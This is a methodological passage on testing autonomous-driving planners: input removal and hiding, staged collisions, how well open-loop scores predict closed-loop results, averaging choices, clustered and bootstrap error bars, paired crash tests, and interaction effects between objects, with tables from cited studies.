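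Driving scores are also noisy. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a single model's Bench2Drive score varies by about 5 points between random seeds, and most published scores come from one run. If an evaluator runs the benchmark once with an object visible and once with it hidden, the scores could differ by 5 points even if the policy ignores the object.

### Tests that hide or remove inputs

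PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, assigns each object an attention weight, a number that describes how strongly the network draws on that object's entry. In an early experiment, PlanT's developers tested whether the object with the highest weight was the one that mattered. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, a rule-based driving program controlled the car but received only the object that PlanT had ranked highest at each time step, and the developers measured how well the program avoided collisions.

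All the other objects stayed in the world, where the car could hit them, so the test used the hidden condition. If the program drives safely, PlanT's ranking usually picks out an object that a competent driver needs to see. But Lusvarghi and Gozalvez argue that this is only indirect evidence about PlanT, because another program does the driving. PlanT could give a pedestrian the highest weight and still not brake. Testing whether PlanT relies on its top-ranked object would require hiding that object from PlanT and letting PlanT drive.

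Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared PlanT 2.0's attention weights with their own relevance score in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The weights were low for some objects that changed the plan and high for others that had little or no effect, especially at intersections and on roads with several lanes. This is consistent with the earlier result, since an object can be important for avoiding a crash even if PlanT 2.0 fails to react to it.

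In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) removed whole kinds of information from their policy, DriveInsight, by setting one input to zero at a time and letting it drive in CARLA. DriveInsight combines camera and laser-scan features with separate inputs for the route, obstacles, traffic lights and the car's speed. The score with all inputs matches their result on a set of 32 routes, each about 70 meters long. In the table, the infraction score is the combined effect of the penalties, where 1 means no infractions.

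| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% | 0.96 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 | 98.43% | 0.95 |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% | 0.93 |
| Camera and laser features | 51.66 | 80.82% | 0.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% | 0.68 |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% | 0.69 |
| Route | 20.64 | 29.03% | 0.64 |

Removing the route lowers the driving score far more than removing the traffic lights, mostly because a car without the route rarely reaches its destination and so scores low on route completion. The infraction scores in the two cases are nearly the same. They don't show how many of the infractions were collisions, so we can't tell from the table which input does the most to protect people.

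Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the obstacle list is insignificant for the final plan. However, the policy's camera and laser features still contained the obstacles, so the result shows only that the list adds little to what the sensors already provide. Testing whether the policy relies on obstacles would require removing them from every input. The difference of 0.44 points is also too small to interpret, because even the 1.31-point increase from removing the high-level command, which tells the car to turn or go straight, was probably chance.

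The results of this experiment are easier to trust because the researchers had randomly masked some of the inputs during training, so a missing input was not entirely new to the policy. They also edited inputs instead of deleting them. When they changed a green light to red in the input, the car braked before the stop line. When they fixed the reported speed at 10 meters per second, the car accelerated noticeably but still avoided obstacles. These edits show how a change affects the driving, which a fall in the overall score doesn't, but the paper describes them only qualitatively.

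### Staged collisions

An evaluator can also add an object that will cause a crash unless the car reacts. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) did this with a simulator that learns to render new camera views from a recorded drive. It placed another vehicle in 14 nuScenes sequences so that a car keeping its speed and steering would hit it after about four seconds. The vehicle was stationary in the lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side. Each scenario was run 100 times with small random changes.

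Ljungbergh and colleagues tested VAD and a similar camera-based planner, UniAD. UniAD normally includes an extra step that pushes the finished plan away from places it expects other objects to occupy. They tested both planners with and without such a step. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that kept the car going straight at constant speed and braked if UniAD's detector found an object within two seconds' travel ahead.

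| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| VAD, network only | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| UniAD with avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD with avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detector | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

Later papers quote collision rates of 89 and 93 percent, which are for the networks alone. VAD was originally designed to run this way, but UniAD was not, and its original version crashed in 69 percent of runs.

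The stationary scenario provides the clearest evidence about reliance. The planners' detectors found the stationary vehicle in at least 96 percent of cases at distances of 5 to 25 meters, and the braking rule avoided most crashes using UniAD's detections. UniAD's network had the same information and still crashed in 88 percent of runs, so detecting the vehicle did little to prevent crashes. Determining whether it helped at all would require a test with the vehicle hidden from UniAD, because the design guarantees a crash only if the car keeps its speed and steering, and UniAD might have slowed down or turned for other reasons.

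Collision rate alone misses part of what the braking rule achieved. Ljungbergh and colleagues also give each run a score of 5 if there is no crash, and otherwise

$$4\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. In the head-on scenario, the rule crashed every time and UniAD's network crashed 98.4 percent of the time, so they look equally bad. But the rule averaged 1.80 points, which means that it cut the impact speed by about 45 percent. UniAD averaged 0.10, and nearly all of that came from the few runs without a crash. Seeing the other vehicle can make a crash much less severe even when it can't prevent one, and an evaluator should report impact speed for this reason.

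The avoidance step shows why a test needs to carry out the plan. The step adjusts each point of the plan separately, and it sometimes pushed the later points past the other vehicle. The car then steered toward that vehicle and accelerated just before impact. A displacement measure would have counted this as a strong response to the other vehicle.

The tests included no pedestrians because the renderer could not reproduce people moving. The other vehicle followed a fixed path and took no action to avoid the crash. Very close objects sometimes looked unnatural, but detection rates were high, so poor images probably don't explain most of the failures.

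### Can open-loop scores replace closed-loop tests?

Closed-loop tests are slow and expensive, so an open-loop score that predicted their results would be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for policies scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. Eight policies had complete results. The table gives the rank correlation of each NAVSIM measure with the Bench2Drive driving score, where 1 means the policies rank in the same order on both.

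| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

The total score predicts the order of the policies well. In a separate set of seven policies, displacement error had a correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score, not significantly different from zero. An open-loop test that checks plans for collisions and progress is therefore much more informative than one that measures distance to the human path.

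With only eight policies, the low correlation of 0.45 for collisions is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.9. The policies are also hard to distinguish on avoiding collisions, since all eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100. Without SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score, the correlation would be 0.67.

The paper attributes SafeDrive's drop to cautious driving, which it says led to penalties for driving slowly. But the comparison uses Bench2Drive's own protocol, which leaves minimum-speed infractions out of the driving score, so those penalties wouldn't explain the drop. Caution may still have lowered SafeDrive's score by leaving routes unfinished.

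Published policies are also hard to compare because they differ in network size, sensors and training data. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by testing 20 versions of their own policy, saved at different points in training. Versions with higher total and progress scores in open loop again tended to have higher driving scores and success rates in closed loop. The open-loop measures for collisions and time to collision were negatively correlated with closed-loop results, so versions whose plans looked safer tended to drive worse. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the replayed traffic in the open-loop test doesn't react to the car. The versions may also have been so similar that random variation in the driving scores influenced the correlations.

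Both studies compare open-loop collisions with a closed-loop measure that depends heavily on progress. A policy that avoids collisions by hardly moving will do well on open-loop collisions and badly on the closed-loop measure, even if the open-loop test predicts its closed-loop collisions perfectly. Neither study reports how well open-loop collisions predict closed-loop collisions, which would be more useful for judging safety.

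The results in *BridgeSim* show that route completion can dominate the driving score. DiffusionDriveV2 had the highest hazard sensitivity in Yang and colleagues' pedestrian tests, but the lowest driving score of the three policies that Zhao and colleagues tested. When the surrounding drivers kept their distance, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 94.6, close to DiffusionDrive's 95.4, but its route completion was much lower, at 46 percent compared with 60 percent. The driving scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it responds better to pedestrians.

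Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the simulation. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once the simulation ran longer than the policies' plans. We would expect this if errors accumulate as the car's earlier actions change the situations it faces. A plan that is reasonably accurate for the next few seconds may still be a poor guide to the rest of the route.

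The choice of closed-loop benchmark matters at least as much. *LaWanle* includes six models with a NAVSIM score. Based on the paper's figures, the rank correlations between that score and success at turning on three photorealistic simulators are −0.09, 0.09 and 0.14. Four of these models planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully on NAVSIM but completed only 9 to 68 percent in closed loop. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model to the same kind of simulator, also finds that open-loop scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability.

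These results come from different simulators than the correlation of 0.90 and cover only turns, so they may not contradict it. Results also differ between the photorealistic simulators. WA-JEPA completed 68 percent of turns on HUGSIM and 9 percent on AlpaSim, and the rank correlation between the two simulators across the study's seven models was about −0.75. The models usually did best on the simulator their developers had used. No single open-loop score could predict both rankings, and a closed-loop result from one simulator is not conclusive evidence of how a policy drives.

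The staged collisions are less direct evidence of the same gap, although they are often cited for it. On the 14 original sequences, the open-loop collision rates of UniAD and VAD within three seconds were 0.21 and 0.11 percent. In the staged scenarios, the networks crashed in about nine runs out of ten. But Ljungbergh and colleagues changed both the scenes and the type of test, and an open-loop test of the staged scenes might have revealed the same failure to brake. The contrast mainly shows that ordinary recordings contain too few dangerous situations.

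All these studies compare the scores of different policies or of different versions of one policy. None of them compares the effect of an intervention in open loop with its effect in closed loop, and a high correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores would not show that the two effects agree. For example, a policy might react to a pedestrian half a second late but still stop in time. Erasing the pedestrian from the first frame leaves the plan unchanged, so the open-loop effect is zero, but hiding the pedestrian throughout a closed-loop run causes a crash. Another policy might swerve away from the pedestrian in one plan and swerve back in the next, which gives a large open-loop effect and no change in collisions. Each policy could still rank the same in open loop as in closed loop.

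To test whether open-loop results predict crashes, an evaluator could apply the same edit in open and closed loop. For each scene, the evaluator would measure how much the smallest clearance in a single plan increases when the pedestrian is visible rather than hidden, then simulate both conditions from the same starting point. If hiding the pedestrian caused the most crashes in the scenes with the largest clearance gains, evaluators could use the open-loop test, which takes less computation, to choose which scenes to simulate.

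## Averaging effects over many scenes

Open-loop and closed-loop tests both give one result per scene, so an evaluator has to combine the results to describe the policy in general. Suppose an engineer erases a pedestrian from each of 100 scenes, and the plan moves by 0.05 meters in 95 of them and by 4 meters in the other five. The median displacement is 0.05 meters and the mean is about 0.25 meters, although no plan moved by close to 0.25 meters.

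### Which scenes the average should describe

The median describes the typical scene, in which erasing the pedestrian made almost no difference. The mean is useful for quantities that add up over many drives, such as crashes or minutes lost, because multiplying it by the number of drives gives the total. Total displacement isn't a useful quantity, and the mean displacement mostly reflects the frequency and size of the few large shifts.

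Neither number shows which five plans moved. They could be the five with a pedestrian in the car's path, which would be good driving, or five with a pedestrian standing safely on the sidewalk, which would mean the policy ignored everyone in the road. An evaluator who cares about safety should average separately over the scenes that need a reaction. If the policies in Yang and colleagues' Singapore tests had gained 2 meters of clearance in each of the 787 cases that needed a reaction and none in the others, the average gain over all 4,428 cases would have been 0.36 meters.

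To describe the worst cases, the evaluator can report the share of scenes in which seeing the pedestrian reduced the clearance by more than, say, half a meter. Such figures depend on very few scenes; in a set of 100, the worst 1 percent is a single scene.

The choice of summary statistic can change how object classes rank. In Panda and colleagues' data, buses have the largest mean displacement of the eight named object classes and cars the second smallest. Fire hydrants rank first by 75th percentile, and cars rank first by largest single shift. Extreme values are more likely to turn up for cars because the data include 1,566 car removals and only 17 hydrant removals. The scenes contained between 6 and 32 objects, so an average over objects gives the most crowded scene about five times the weight of the least crowded one. Averaging within each scene first would weight the scenes equally.

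Yang and colleagues show that the ranking of driving policies can depend heavily on which scenes are averaged. They scored their six policies with NAVSIM's extended score, first on all 783 Singapore scenes and then on the 246 with a pedestrian near the car's path. AutoVLA fell from first place to fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 from third to last, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.09. Map-compliance checks accounted for 95 percent of the spread in the full-set score, so a policy's behavior around pedestrians hardly affected that score.

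An average can also rise either because more scenes show an effect or because the effect in each scene grows. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, separated these two causes for NoRD, a planner trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its average progress score by 0.091. The share of plans that passed the collision and road-edge checks rose from 81.7 to 92.3 percent, while progress among the passing plans stayed at about 0.85. The average therefore rose because the planner failed fewer scenes, not because it got farther on the scenes it already handled.

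### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose seeing the pedestrian raises the clearance by 2 meters in 20 of 100 scenes, lowers it by 2 meters in another 20, and changes nothing in the other 60. The signed mean is zero and the absolute mean is 0.8 meters. The signed mean shows that the policy gains no clearance overall, but a policy that never reacts would also have a signed mean of zero. The absolute mean shows that the policy reacts, but it would also be 0.8 meters if all 40 reactions raised the clearance. Reporting the signed mean with the number of scenes that improved and the number that worsened distinguishes this policy from both of the others.

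An influential benchmark uses the absolute version. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, deleted road users from recorded scenes and measured how much the error of several trajectory predictors changed. These models forecast the recording car's path and do not drive it. With $E(p_i)$ for the error in scene $i$ before the deletion and $E(p'_i)$ for the error after it, their measure is

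$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|E(p'_i) - E(p_i)\big| .$$

They introduced it because deleting road users often improved the predictions. The error of one model, MultiPath++, fell in 43 to 51 percent of scenes, depending on which road users they deleted, and these gains canceled most of the losses in the signed average. The table gives the errors in meters for three models after every road user that human labelers had judged irrelevant was deleted.

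| Model | Error before | Error after | Signed change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | +0.019 | 0.141 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | +0.013 | 0.101 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | +0.015 | 0.067 |

The average absolute change and the average signed change in error can be combined to separate losses from gains. Half their sum is the average loss per scene, and half their difference is the average gain. For MultiPath++, the deletions increased error in some scenes and reduced it in others. Averaged over all scenes, the increases came to 0.080 meters per scene and the reductions to 0.061 meters.

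*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found similar cancellation in newer predictors. On nuScenes, the QEANet model had an average error of 1.053 meters with all surrounding road users in its input and 1.116 meters with none. Some road users improved its predictions considerably and others made them worse, so the small difference in average error doesn't show that the model hardly uses them.

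The absolute change in error doesn't show direction, so a model that the deletions helped can score the same as one they harmed. Like any comparison of errors, it also misses changes in the predictions that leave the error the same. Because Roelofs and colleagues score only the best of six predictions, it can miss changes in the other five. Averaging also obscures large differences between scenes, since the error changed by less than 0.1 meters in most scenes but by as much as 8 meters in some.

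Noise inflates absolute changes, as it does displacements, and adding scenes doesn't remove the inflation. If the difference in clearance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, a policy that ignores pedestrians will have a mean absolute change of about 0.4 meters.

Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predictions directly, to avoid depending on the recorded path. They drew each set of six on a grid of half-meter squares and divided the number of squares that both sets crossed by the number that either set crossed. This measure ignores timing, so it doesn't distinguish a car that brakes hard and then makes up the distance from one that never slows down.

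### Averaging ratios

When the effect is a ratio, the evaluator has to decide whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose removing a pedestrian moves the plan by 0.5 meters in each of two scenes, while relighting moves it by 0.05 meters in the first and 2 meters in the second. The ratios of pedestrian to lighting displacement are 10 and 0.25, and their mean is 5.1, which suggests that the pedestrian matters far more than the lighting. Dividing the mean displacements gives 0.5 / 1.025 = 0.49, which suggests that the lighting matters more.

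The mean of the ratios depends almost entirely on the first scene, where the denominator was nearly zero. The ratio of the means, which Yang and colleagues use for lighting, gives more weight to scenes where relighting moved the plan far. Their exposure measure is the planned distance divided by the human driver's distance, and they leave out frames in which the human hardly moved to avoid tiny denominators.

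The same choice arises with crashes per kilometer. If one run ends in a crash after 100 meters and another covers 9.9 kilometers safely, the average of the two rates is 5 crashes per kilometer. Dividing total crashes by total distance gives 0.1, which is the better estimate of how often the policy crashes.

### Frames from one scene are not independent

Thirty frames from one drive past a crossing show the same pedestrian on the same street. If the policy misjudges the first frame, it will probably misjudge the others, so the frames contain much less information than 30 separate encounters would. With $m$ frames per scene and a correlation $\rho$ between the effects in any two frames of a scene, $n$ frames are worth about

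$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 20 scenes with 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 frames are worth about 39. A confidence interval that treats all 600 as independent is only a quarter as wide as it should be.

The error can be larger in continuous recordings. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), a paper on estimating a vehicle's own motion, gives an example with 1,000 successive scans. Their scores have a standard deviation of 1 centimeter and a correlation of 0.99 from one scan to the next. Treating the scans as independent gives a 95 percent interval of ±0.06 centimeters, but the correct interval is ±0.83 centimeters.

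One remedy is a standard error that allows for groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for paired comparisons. With $d_{ic}$ for the effect in frame $i$ of scene $c$, such as the clearance with the pedestrian visible minus the clearance with the pedestrian hidden, and $\bar d$ for the average over all $n$ frames, it is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^{2}} .$$

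The formula adds up the deviations within a scene before squaring them, so the standard error grows if every frame in the scene lies above the average, while deviations in both directions mostly cancel. Miller applied the single-model version of this correction to tests of language models in which several questions share one passage. The correction tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by only 10 percent on another, so an evaluator can't guess its size in advance.

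The other remedy, the bootstrap, also works for medians and ratios. The evaluator randomly draws as many scenes as the original set contains, with replacement, so some scenes appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator includes all frames from each drawn scene and keeps its original and edited runs together, then recomputes the whole statistic, including both means if it is a ratio of means. The evaluator repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

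*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) resamples whole scenarios in this way when it measures which driving rules influence a planner. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same with nuScenes scenes in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. One collision alarm scored 42.7 out of 100 at picking out dangerous plans, with an interval from 30.5 to 56.2. The interval is wide for 4,650 frames, partly because the frames come from at most 150 scenes and partly because few of the plans would have collided.

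Evaluators should compare policies on the same sample of scenes, so that a sample with many hard scenes affects every policy. *PlanContext* (2026) did this for 23 driving models on 5,911 scenes. Even with that many scenes, it could not separate neighboring models ranked second to seventh.

Scenes from the same drive can also be related. Zhu and colleagues computed intervals by scene and again by driving log, which keeps all scenes from one recording together. Reinforcement learning lowered the ReCogDrive planner's score for driving on the correct side of the road by 0.013. The interval by scene ran from −0.015 to −0.011, and the interval by log from −0.021 to −0.008, about three times as wide. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, had a smaller decline that was distinguishable from zero when the interval was computed by scene but not by log.

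The safest choice is therefore to resample the largest unit whose parts might be related. Roelofs and colleagues' examples, for instance, are overlapping nine-second windows from 20-second recordings, so some of them share the same seconds of driving. But there may be few of these larger units. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether models follow spoken-style instructions, had only 19 original recordings for its NAVSIM intervals, so those intervals are themselves rough estimates.

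Running each scene several times doesn't replace adding scenes. If the true effect varies between scenes with variance $V$ and each run adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then averaging $K$ runs in each of $n$ independent scenes gives a mean with variance

$$\frac{V+\sigma^2/K}{n} .$$

Suppose the true effect varies across scenes with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. Going from one run per scene to 16 cuts the standard error of the average effect by 10 percent. Doubling the number of scenes, with one run each, cuts it by 29 percent and takes an eighth as much computation.

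### Testing crash outcomes in pairs

For each scene, the evaluator knows whether the car crashes with the pedestrian visible and whether it crashes with the pedestrian hidden. Scenes in which the car crashes both times or neither time don't show whether seeing the pedestrian helped or hurt, so the evidence comes from scenes in which it crashes only once. If seeing the pedestrian made no difference and these changes in outcome were due to chance, each would be as likely to be a crash prevented as a crash caused.

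Yang and colleagues applied this test to their open-loop plans, counting a plan that touches the pedestrian as a collision. For DiffusionDrive, seeing the pedestrian prevented nine collisions and caused five. The chance that 14 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as nine to five is

$$p = 2\times\frac{1+14+91+364+1001+2002}{2^{14}} \approx 0.42 ,$$

where the numerator counts the ways to get five heads or fewer. A split like this would happen by luck in about four out of ten tests. For SimLingo, seeing the pedestrian prevented 21 collisions and caused 30, which gives a $p$ of about 0.26.

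Seeing the pedestrian may still help DiffusionDrive, despite these results. Only 14 outcomes changed, so the split would have had to be at least 12 to 2 for the p-value to fall below the usual limit of 0.05. Nine of the 14 changes were prevented collisions, which is compatible with a true share from 35 to 87 percent.

The pairing matters because different behavior can produce the same two collision rates. Suppose a policy crashes in 30 of 100 scenes with the pedestrian hidden and in 20 with the pedestrian visible. If seeing the pedestrian prevented ten crashes and caused none, $p$ is 0.002. If it prevented 25 and caused 15, $p$ is 0.15, and the policy has a serious problem that an evaluator couldn't detect from the two rates alone. The evaluator should still report the total number of scenes, because ten fewer crashes in 100 scenes is a much larger benefit than ten fewer in 10,000.

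The coin-toss calculation assumes that the changed outcomes are independent. Yang and colleagues test the same frame at several speeds, so two changes can come from one frame. A stricter test would toss one coin per scene, reverse the direction of all that scene's changes if it lands heads, and count how often, over many repetitions, the result is at least as uneven as the real one.

### The largest of many effects

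Evaluators often remove every object in a scene, one at a time, and report the one with the largest measured effect. This object tends to have both a real effect and a random error that inflates its measurement, so its reported effect is too large on average. Suppose 15 objects each move the plan by 0.3 meters, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. The largest measurement will be about 0.47 meters on average. With 32 objects it will be about 0.51 meters, so crowded scenes appear to contain more influential objects even when every object has the same effect.

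The simplest correction is to choose the object with one set of runs and measure its effect with another. Panda and colleagues could have picked the top object from one of their three runs and reported its displacement in the other two. Averaging all three, as they did, reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. New seeds also can't correct a bad edit, because if the image generator left a strange patch where an object had been, that object could rank first in every run.

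Counts of how often each class has the largest effect need to be compared with how common the class is. Cars had the largest effect in 37 percent of Panda and colleagues' scenes, more than any other class, but they made up 51 percent of the objects. Trucks had the largest effect in 14 percent of scenes and made up only 6 percent of the objects. By this comparison, trucks are unusually influential and cars are not. The tennis racket that had the largest effect in its scene was the only one in the data, and a few odd results like this are to be expected among about 3,000 removals.

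Jost and colleagues used recorded paths to identify the road users that improved QEANet's predictions, then ran the model with only those and found that its error fell from 1.053 to 0.961 meters. Selecting road users this way would lower the error even if they shifted the predictions at random, because about half would happen to shift them toward the recorded path. Which road users helped stayed consistent when they changed the seed used for prediction in one trained model, but the results from five separately trained copies matched only about as often as expected by chance. The set of helpful road users therefore depends on the particular trained network and is a poor guide to what any competent driver would need to see.

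The same problem arises when choosing among measures. If there are no real effects, about two of 42 tests at the 5 percent level will still appear significant. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence when there were more tests, and they counted every test in the original set, including those they left out of their main tables. An evaluator can also write down predictions before looking at the data.

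### How many frames a verdict needs

Yang and colleagues estimated how much data their measures require. From the 170 frames that all six policies could use, they drew smaller samples 400 times at each size and recorded how much the results varied. They then fitted the curve

$$\text{sd}(n) = a\sqrt{\frac1n-\frac1{170}} ,$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $a$ describes how much a measure varies from frame to frame.

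| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Relighting moves the plan farther than removing the pedestrian | 14, for all six policies |
| Exposure differs from the human driver's | 51, for four policies |
| Hazard sensitivity differs from zero | 57 to 1,326, depending on the policy |

The number of frames needed depends partly on how far the result lies from its threshold. Halving that distance quadruples the number. The lighting ratios were all far below 1, so a few frames were enough. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 plan to drive about as far as the human did, so showing that their exposure differs from the human's would take hundreds or thousands of frames.

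Hazard sensitivity, the safety gained by seeing the pedestrian, is the most relevant of these measures to safety, but it also needs the most frames. It uses only cases that need a reaction, and the pool contained few. The curve fitted poorly for some policies, and for four of them the required number of frames is an extrapolation because it exceeds the 170 available. SimLingo has no figure because its hazard sensitivity is almost exactly zero.

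Rankings needed fewer frames than most verdicts did. With 10 frames, 96 percent of the samples ranked the policies by exposure in roughly the same order as the full pool (a rank correlation of at least 0.6). Specificity, which measures how steady the plan stays when no reaction is needed, took 40 frames to reach 99 percent. Hazard sensitivity reached only 84 percent with 90 frames, and even that figure is inflated because a sample of 90 contains more than half of the pool it is compared with.

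All these numbers are probably too low for a new city. Yang and colleagues sampled single frames rather than whole scenes, and they treat a few dozen frames as equivalent to 3 to 13 recorded scenes. If frames within a scene resemble each other, an evaluator who collects 51 frames from a few streets will learn less than the table suggests.

### From Boston to Singapore

A sample large enough to describe one city can still be a poor guide to another. Yang and colleagues tested this by first measuring policies on 88 nuScenes frames from Boston, where traffic keeps right. Before computing any results for 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, they fixed seven predictions and the rules for judging them. The test covers five policies and excludes Alpamayo 1.5, which came out later and was measured in both cities at once.

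| Prediction for Singapore | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Relighting moves every policy's plan farther than removing the pedestrian | Upper limits of the ratio at most 0.70 | Yes |
| Hazard sensitivity is below 0.15 for every policy, including the upper limit of its interval | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two policies | No |
| Policies keep their order on exposure | Rank correlation 0.90 | Yes |
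| Policies keep their order on specificity, with SimLingo last | Rank correlation 0.60 | Yes |
| More than 70 percent of values fall within their Boston intervals | 60 percent | No |
| Policies whose plans respond in less similar ways to relighting and removal differ less between cities | Rank correlation −0.90, the opposite | No |
| SimLingo collides most, and seeing the pedestrian changes its rate by less than 3 points | Difference of 2.7 points | Yes |

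Four of the seven predictions held, and the policies' rankings carried over better than their values did. Of the two rankings, the one for specificity has weaker evidence. Its correlation of 0.60 only just met the required minimum, and a random ranking of five policies would satisfy the whole prediction, which also put SimLingo last, about 9 percent of the time.

The failure on hazard sensitivity is mostly due to imprecise estimates. The estimates for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were 0.09 and 0.11, below the limit of 0.15, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above it. The drift in the values seems more likely to be real. Given the two sample sizes, we would expect about 88 percent of the Singapore values to fall within the Boston intervals if nothing had changed between the cities, but only nine of the 15 did. If the intervals ignored the similarity of frames within a scene,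 they would be too narrow, which could explain some of the misses.

Yang and colleagues then tested which Boston measure best predicted how often each of the six policies kept clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. Specificity did best, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the policies' NAVSIM leaderboard scores. They did not preregister this comparison, and specificity was the best of five candidates tested on only six policies, so 0.83 is probably too high. Counting how often the plans hit a pedestrian in the unedited nuScenes frames gave a correlation of 0.81. The edited images therefore added little to predicting which policies will come too close to pedestrians in a new city, although they help explain why a policy stays clear.

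## Interaction effects when several objects matter together

When two objects influence the car together, removing one object at a time can give a misleading answer in every scene. A larger sample makes the average effect more precise, but it doesn't correct this error.

### Two vehicles at a junction

A car waits at a T-junction to turn left while two vehicles, A and B, approach with right of way. Lusvarghi and colleagues use this case to criticize tests that remove objects. Suppose the outcome is lost progress, the distance by which the car's plan falls short of its plan for an empty road. Suppose also that the car loses 0 meters with no other vehicle present and 6 meters with A, B or both.

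The *leave-one-out effect* is the change when the evaluator removes one object from the full scene. Without A, the car still waits for B, so the effect of A is 6 − 6 = 0 meters. The effect of B is also 0, so both vehicles appear irrelevant even though they are the only reason to wait. The *add-one-in effect* is the change when the evaluator adds one object to an empty scene. Either vehicle alone makes the car wait, so each has an effect of 6 meters.

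Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out shows that the policy doesn't need A in order to wait while B is there, and add-one-in shows that A alone would be enough. But the add-one-in effects sum to 12 meters, twice what the car actually loses. The *interaction effect* measures this discrepancy as the joint effect minus the two single effects. With $f$ for the outcome given the objects in brackets, and $\varnothing$ for the empty scene,

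$$I_{AB} = \big[f(A,B)-f(\varnothing)\big] - \big[f(A)-f(\varnothing)\big] - \big[f(B)-f(\varnothing)\big].$$

Here the interaction is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 meters. With two objects, it also equals either object's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one-in effect, or 0 − 6.

Roelofs and colleagues described this problem in 2022, using the example of two pedestrians blocking a car's path. It was one of their reasons for asking people, instead of an algorithm, which road users mattered. Annotators found at least two important objects in 46 percent of the 409 simulated traffic videos that Gupta and colleagues collected, though two important objects don't necessarily make each other redundant. Gupta and colleagues' method can catch some vehicles that removal alone would miss, because it also counts those that a sudden maneuver would make dangerous.

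An object that is redundant in one plan can also start to matter a few seconds later. Suppose the policy plans four seconds ahead, A clears the junction after four seconds, and B arrives after six. Removing B from the input leaves the current plan unchanged, because the car waits for A for all four seconds. In closed loop, with B hidden from the policy but still on the road, the car would let A pass and then turn in front of B. So a leave-one-out effect of zero is not evidence that the policy could safely ignore B.

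### A parked van and an oncoming car

A car is driving on a two-lane road with a van parked in its lane and another car coming the other way. If only the van is there, the car steers around it without losing time. If only the oncoming car is there, the two cars pass each other in their own lanes. With both present, the car has to stop behind the van and loses 6 meters.

| Objects present | Lost progress at the junction | Lost progress behind the van |
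|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m | 0 m |
| Vehicle A / van | 6 m | 0 m |
| Vehicle B / oncoming car | 6 m | 0 m |
| Both | 6 m | 6 m |
| Interaction effect | −6 m | +6 m |

Now add-one-in gives zero for both objects, while leave-one-out gives 6 meters for each. The single-object effects again fail to sum to the 6 meters lost, whichever method the evaluator uses. (Shapley values are one way to divide the total between the objects.)

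The choice of outcome also affects which objects an add-one-in test detects. Steering around the van moves the plan sideways without reducing progress, so a test based on plan displacement would detect the van. It would still miss the oncoming car, which could cause a head-on collision.

### Measuring a pair

To measure an interaction, an evaluator runs the policy in four conditions: with neither object, with each one alone, and with both. The interaction is the shift in the plan with both objects present minus the sum of the shifts each causes alone. The shifts need a sign to show their direction. Suppose one object moves the plan 1 meter to the left, another moves it 1 meter to the right, and the plan doesn't move when both are present. The two signed shifts cancel, so there is no interaction. Using unsigned distances of 1, 1 and 0 meters would instead give an interaction of −2 meters.

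For a question about safety, the evaluator should hide the objects from the policy but leave them in the simulated world, as in the comparison of visible and hidden pedestrians.

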